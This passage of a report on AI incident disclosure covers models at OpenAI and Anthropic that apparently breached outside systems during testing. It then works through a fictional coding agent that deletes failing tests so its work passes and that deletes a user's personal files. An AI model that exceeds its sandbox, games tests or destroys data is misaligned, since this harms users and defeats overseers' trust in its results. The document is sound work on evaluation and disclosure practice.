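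OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists Anthropic's responses as a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes. Anthropic also widened its search by scanning millions of transcripts, as described earlier.

### Whether the disclosures were voluntary

Anthropic's case is the best evidence that developers will report failures voluntarily. Two of the three organisations did not know that anyone had entered their systems, so Anthropic could probably have kept those incidents secret. It made them public and encouraged other developers to search their own records.

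OpenAI also published more than it had to. It disclosed the mistaken advice of 27 June and the break-ins on its own systems, which no outsider had reported. When METR's investigators said their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. The California and EU laws did not require this much public detail, because incident reports under those laws go to authorities.

OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack on Hugging Face secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to law enforcement and had an OpenAI server's name in its evidence. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it made the announcement. If OpenAI had stayed silent, investigators might well have identified it within weeks, and the concealment would have become a scandal of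 its own.

Outside pressure continued after the first announcement. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI had already said on 21 July that it would share more after completing its investigation, so the pressure may have affected the timing or level of detail more than the decision to publish.

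Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement, so its disclosure was not entirely independent. Meta disclosed failures on 5 August, 15 days after OpenAI. Three disclosures in about two weeks suggest that one company's admission made it easier or more urgent for others to look for and report problems. The dates alone can't show which of these reasons mattered to Meta.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic published quickly once they understood that their models had harmed outsiders, but it took an outside event to make them realize this or start looking. OpenAI was much less open about the earlier failures that had stayed mostly inside its own systems, even though some of its staff knew about them.

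A reporting deadline alone would not have sped up Anthropic's disclosure much, because Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late July. If it had been required to search evaluation transcripts for unauthorised internet access, it could have found the earliest of the incidents in April. A duty to report near misses might have helped with OpenAI's failures in May and June, if staff had recognised them as near misses.

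Disclosure also carries legal risks. Schneier asks why OpenAI should not face charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against breaking into computers. But Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The threat of prosecution gives companies another reason not to look for failures, but if reporting an incident protected a company from all penalties, the company would have less reason to make its evaluations secure. A company that hides an incident should therefore face heavier penalties than one that reports the same incident promptly.

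METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. If the logs recorded when each company first noticed a failure, outsiders with access to them could calculate what share of known incidents became public and how long the companies waited to disclose them.

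## An example report, from the plan to a correction after release

An ordinary spreadsheet is enough to keep the kind of log METR wants. The example in this section is fictional, including the agent, the numbers and the user who complains.

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent and tests it once on each of 400 programming tasks. The protocol has one outcome, the share of tasks on which the software's own tests pass when the agent finishes. The agent succeeds on 220 of the 400, or 55%. The team counts dates from the date of the protocol, which is day 0.

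### The clause in the protocol

The protocol can't list surprises, but it can fix what people will do about them. A short clause is enough:

> **Unplanned findings**
>
> 1. A reviewer who did not build the agent will read 60 full transcripts chosen at random from the 400 runs.
> 2. If anyone sees the agent do something that the task did not call for and that a user might object to, they will log it the same day, even if the test may have caused it.
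> 3. If the behaviour could change the planned score or destroy someone's work, the team will search all 400 runs for it before publishing.
> 4. The person on duty will stop all runs if the agent contacts any system or agent outside its own sandbox, destroys or exposes real data, or interferes with monitoring. The evaluation lead and the security lead must both agree to a restart.
> 5. The security lead will hear of a stop within an hour, and the product lead will hear of any other serious finding within one working day. The team will warn outsiders as soon as it knows of a precaution they can take.

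A needless log entry takes a few minutes, so the logging rule is deliberately loose. The stopping rule has to be specific because the person on duty may have to apply it alone at night. Under this wording, OpenAI's responders would have stopped the run of 27 June 2026, when they found agents using a package server as a message board.

Choosing the transcripts at random also matters, because people looking for faults tend to read failed runs, and in this example most of the cases are in runs the team scored as successes.

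### The log entries

On day 14, after the team has seen the scores, the reviewer finds two transcripts in which the agent deleted tests that its code had failed. The remaining tests passed.

Clause 3 now requires a search. A script compares the test files before and after each of the 400 runs and flags 21 runs in which tests disappeared. Two people read all 21 and reject 12 because the instructions in those runs told the agent to remove outdated tests. They can tell only because the transcripts include the full instructions, which Kirgis and colleagues consider essential for judging whether an agent has cheated. Nine cases remain, including the first two, and seven of the nine had counted as successes.

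For a safety finding like this one, Kirgis and colleagues think a few confirmed incidents may be enough. They advise evaluators to worry most about missed cases, since people can easily remove false alarms by hand when the behaviour is rare. Estimating the rate requires more care with both missed cases and false alarms, so on day 18 the team sets a definition of the behaviour in a second protocol, runs the agent on 1,000 new tasks and finds 14 cases.

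The developer releases the agent and publishes the report on day 35. On day 52, a user writes that the agent has deleted personal files.

| | Entry 1: first sighting | Entry 2: full search | Entry 3: new runs | Entry 4: user's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Day 14, after the team saw the scores | Day 17 | Day 28 | Day 52, 17 days after release |
| Route of discovery | Reviewer reading transcripts | Script, then two readers | Planned test under the second protocol | Email from a user |
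| Definition | None yet | Agent deletes a failing test that the task did not tell it to remove | Same as entry 2, fixed on day 18 | The user's own description |
| Cases and denominator | 2 of 60 transcripts | 9 of 400 runs, including the 2 in entry 1 | 14 of 1,000 runs | 1 report; denominator unknown |
| Search effort | 60 transcripts read in full | All 400 runs compared by script; 21 read | All 1,000 compared by script; flagged runs read | None before the email |
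| Severity | Moderate: broken code looks finished, but the user can restore the tests | Moderate | Moderate | Serious: the user had no backup |
| Effect on planned result | Unknown | 55% falls to 53.25% if the 7 successes count as failures | None | None |
| People told | Evaluation lead, day 14 | Product lead, day 17 | Product lead, day 28; public, day 35 | Security lead, day 52; all users, day 54 |
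| Withheld, and why | Task texts, so that later models cannot train on them | Task texts | Task texts | User's name and file names, for privacy |

Each entry needs its own column because the numbers measure different things. Adding them up would count the first two cases twice and mix cases found by chance with results from a planned test.

Withholding the task texts makes it harder for outsiders to check the team's judgement. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them, which would let the evaluators read the 12 rejected runs and dispute the team's judgement if they disagreed.

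The log should also record faults in the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, reports a major bug in one agent's scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. The researchers found the bug only after they had finished evaluating the agent, and they removed the scaffold from their analysis. If that had happened here, the "effect on planned result" row would list the discarded runs.

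### The results as published on day 35

The report puts the findings in separate parts, and each label tells readers how the team came by the number:

> The **planned result** is that the agent succeeded on 220 of 400 tasks (55%; 95% interval 50% to 60%), scored by the rule in our protocol. In seven of these successes, it had deleted a failing test. Counting those seven as failures, a stricter rule we chose after seeing the scores, gives 213 of 400 (53.25%). The deletions are an **unplanned, exploratory finding**. A reviewer saw the agent delete failing tests in two of 60 randomly chosen transcripts. We then wrote a definition and found nine cases in all 400 runs, including those two. We searched because we had already seen the behaviour, so these figures may overstate how often it happens. We then **confirmed** this chance finding under a new protocol, with the definition and the number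 of runs fixed beforehand. In 1,000 runs on new tasks, the agent deleted a failing test in 14 (1.4%; 95% interval 0.8% to 2.3%). We did **not assess** whether the agent deletes files outside its task folder, and the test machines held no personal files. We know of no case in which it has deleted a user's files.

The apparent rate falls at each step, from 3.3% of the transcripts to 2.25% of the original runs and 1.4% of the new ones. Rates based on a first sighting tend to be too high, although the samples here are small enough that chance could explain the drop. The last figure is the best of the three estimates of how often the agent deletes tests.

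The stricter score is 1.75 percentage points lower. That difference is well within the uncertainty of about five points either way, but it could change the agent's rank among agents with similar scores.

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to start by counting a behaviour separately in successful and failed runs. Here the agent deleted failing tests in 3.2% of its successful runs (7 of 220) and 1.1% of its failed runs (2 of 180). If all nine cases had occurred in failed runs, the behaviour would have been just as worrying for users but would not have inflated the score.

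The team reports its change of scoring rule in one sentence. A project with several changes needs a table like the one Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) include in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. They list every change they made to their methods after registering their review, with the reason and timing. They also say which changes affected the choice of studies and which affected only the analysis.

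### The addendum on day 54

The user's email makes the last sentence of the report untrue. That sentence was never worth much, because hardly anyone had run the agent near personal files before release. The team leaves the original text online and adds a dated notice at the top:

> **Addendum 1, day 54.** On day 52, a user reported that version 1.0 of the agent deleted personal files from their home folder during a coding task. The user had given the agent access to the whole machine. We have one report and do not know how many people have used the agent in this way, so we cannot give a rate. We have not reproduced the deletion and do not know its cause. Our evaluation did not test for it. Until we know more, we recommend backing up your files and giving the agent access only to the project folder. We withdraw the sentence "We know of no case in which it has deleted a user's files." The planned,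 unplanned and confirmed results have not changed. We will post an update by day 68, even if we have not found the cause.

The notice gives the facts that a public incident database would need. According to the AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide*, editors should be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. They also check that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI.

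The guide distinguishes a report, which is a piece of evidence, from an incident, which is the event. If a newspaper later covers this user's loss, the team has two reports of one incident. If another user loses files, there are two incidents. A developer that counts every email and news story as a separate incident could easily overstate the problem, and one that treats every new complaint as a repeat of the first could miss that the problem is spreading.

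Nothing in the addendum belongs in the "confirmed" part of the report yet. To move the case there, the team would have to place dummy personal files on test machines, give the agent the same access and set the number of runs in advance. In the meantime, the team could use FLARE-AI's form to pass the case to other developers quickly.

### What the medical checklists require

Two reporting guidelines for medical AI cover errors directly. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials of AI systems in health care, and DECIDE-AI is for the earlier stage when doctors first use a system on a small number of real patients.

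*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the 2010 CONSORT checklist. Under item 19, authors must describe any analysis of performance errors and how they identified them. If they neither planned nor did such an analysis, they must justify that. Liu and colleagues included the item partly because AI errors can be hard to foresee and could do great damage at scale.

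A performance error is any failure of the AI to perform as expected, and the investigators decide what to count. They can therefore include a failure nobody predicted, but they can also define errors so narrowly that they find none. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the protocol for a review of such trials, notes that researchers still do not clearly understand how to analyse performance errors or which harms to look for.

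*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, covers safety and errors in three sections of a study report. In the methods, authors explain how they defined and identified significant errors. In the results, they list the errors with their rates, apparent causes and possible effects on patients, and say whether the errors could be corrected. In the discussion, they explain what the errors indicate about the system's safety.

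| Information about an error | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI | The fictional log |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people found it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Definition | Yes, chosen by the investigators | Yes, for significant errors | Yes, once written |
| Rate | Not specifically | Yes | Yes, if there is a denominator |
| Amount of searching | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the protocol named the error | No, though other analyses need such a label | No | Yes |
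| Cause, and whether it can be corrected | Only ways to reduce the risk | Yes | No |
| Whom the team told, and when | No | No | Yes |
| Errors found after the study | No | No | Yes |

The log should add a row for the source of each error, based on the DECIDE-AI checklist. Authors using that checklist report whether an error came from the AI's recommendation, the supporting software or hardware, or the user. Recording this would help with the case of the deleted personal files, since the user had given the agent full access, and the developer may have made full access the default.

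Liu and colleagues call for monitoring after deployment, but only in their discussion. Vasey and colleagues state that their checklist does not replace reports to regulators. Both guidelines therefore fit the addendum poorly, and neither was meant for it. CONSORT-AI's numbering is also out of date, because the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has replaced the checklist that CONSORT-AI extends.

Vasey and colleagues also explain that authors can satisfy an item by stating that they did not do an analysis, and why, so the developer in the example could have met that standard without reading any transcripts.

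### How well researchers follow these checklists

Ko and colleagues examined 74 reports of randomised trials in which patients, clinicians or members of the public used generative AI for a medical purpose. Only 27 (36.5%) fully reported item 19. The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI were not detectably better on this item, but with so few reports, a real difference could have gone undetected.

The 36.5% reflects a demanding standard. Ko and colleagues split item 19 into questions about how the researchers identified errors, which cases they found, what the errors implied and how to reduce the risk. A report had to answer all of them or explain why there was no analysis. Even the fictional report would fall short, because it doesn't tell users how to keep tests from being deleted. One more sentence would fix that: "Users can prevent this by making the test folder read-only."

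Only 17 of the 74 reports (23%) gave full details of the AI's version. The fictional team would need those details before it could try to reproduce the user's loss.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, against DECIDE-AI. On average, the studies met 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones, which include those on errors. None cited DECIDE-AI, but nine came out before its publication in May 2022. Scoring of the error list was lenient, since a study got the point for giving any one of the four details.

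### What each side would still change

People who want to base conclusions on planned results would move the 53.25% out of the "planned" part, because the team chose the scoring rule behind it after seeing the scores. They have a point about the label, but a reader who sees only the 55% would not know that seven of the successes involved deleted tests. A fair compromise is to leave the number where it is and call it an "unplanned rescoring". They could also fault the protocol for naming no harms, an omission that Cochrane's rules on critical outcomes discourage. The team could have named lost files as a harm in advance and put some dummy files on the test machines.

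People who want every harm reported would object that 60 transcripts are too few. With nine cases among 400 runs, a random sample of 60 would miss all nine about 23% of the time, and the team would have published the 55% figure with no warning. These critics would want people to read more transcripts, or a language model to screen all 400 for anything odd. They would also want a supplement with the rest of the log, including the 12 rejected runs. The script looks only for deleted tests, so it would have missed an agent that kept a test but rewrote it to accept any answer.

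Those who treat an unplanned failure as an incident would object that the product lead knew about the deleted tests on day 17, but the public did not learn of them until day 35. That delay did little harm if no customer had the agent before release. But if some customers were already using a preview version, the team should have warned them on day 17, without waiting for the 1,000 new runs.

They would also question the two days between the user's email and the addendum. The team needed some time to ask the user for the version and the access settings, but it could have advised users to back up their files the same day, because that advice didn't depend on the answers.
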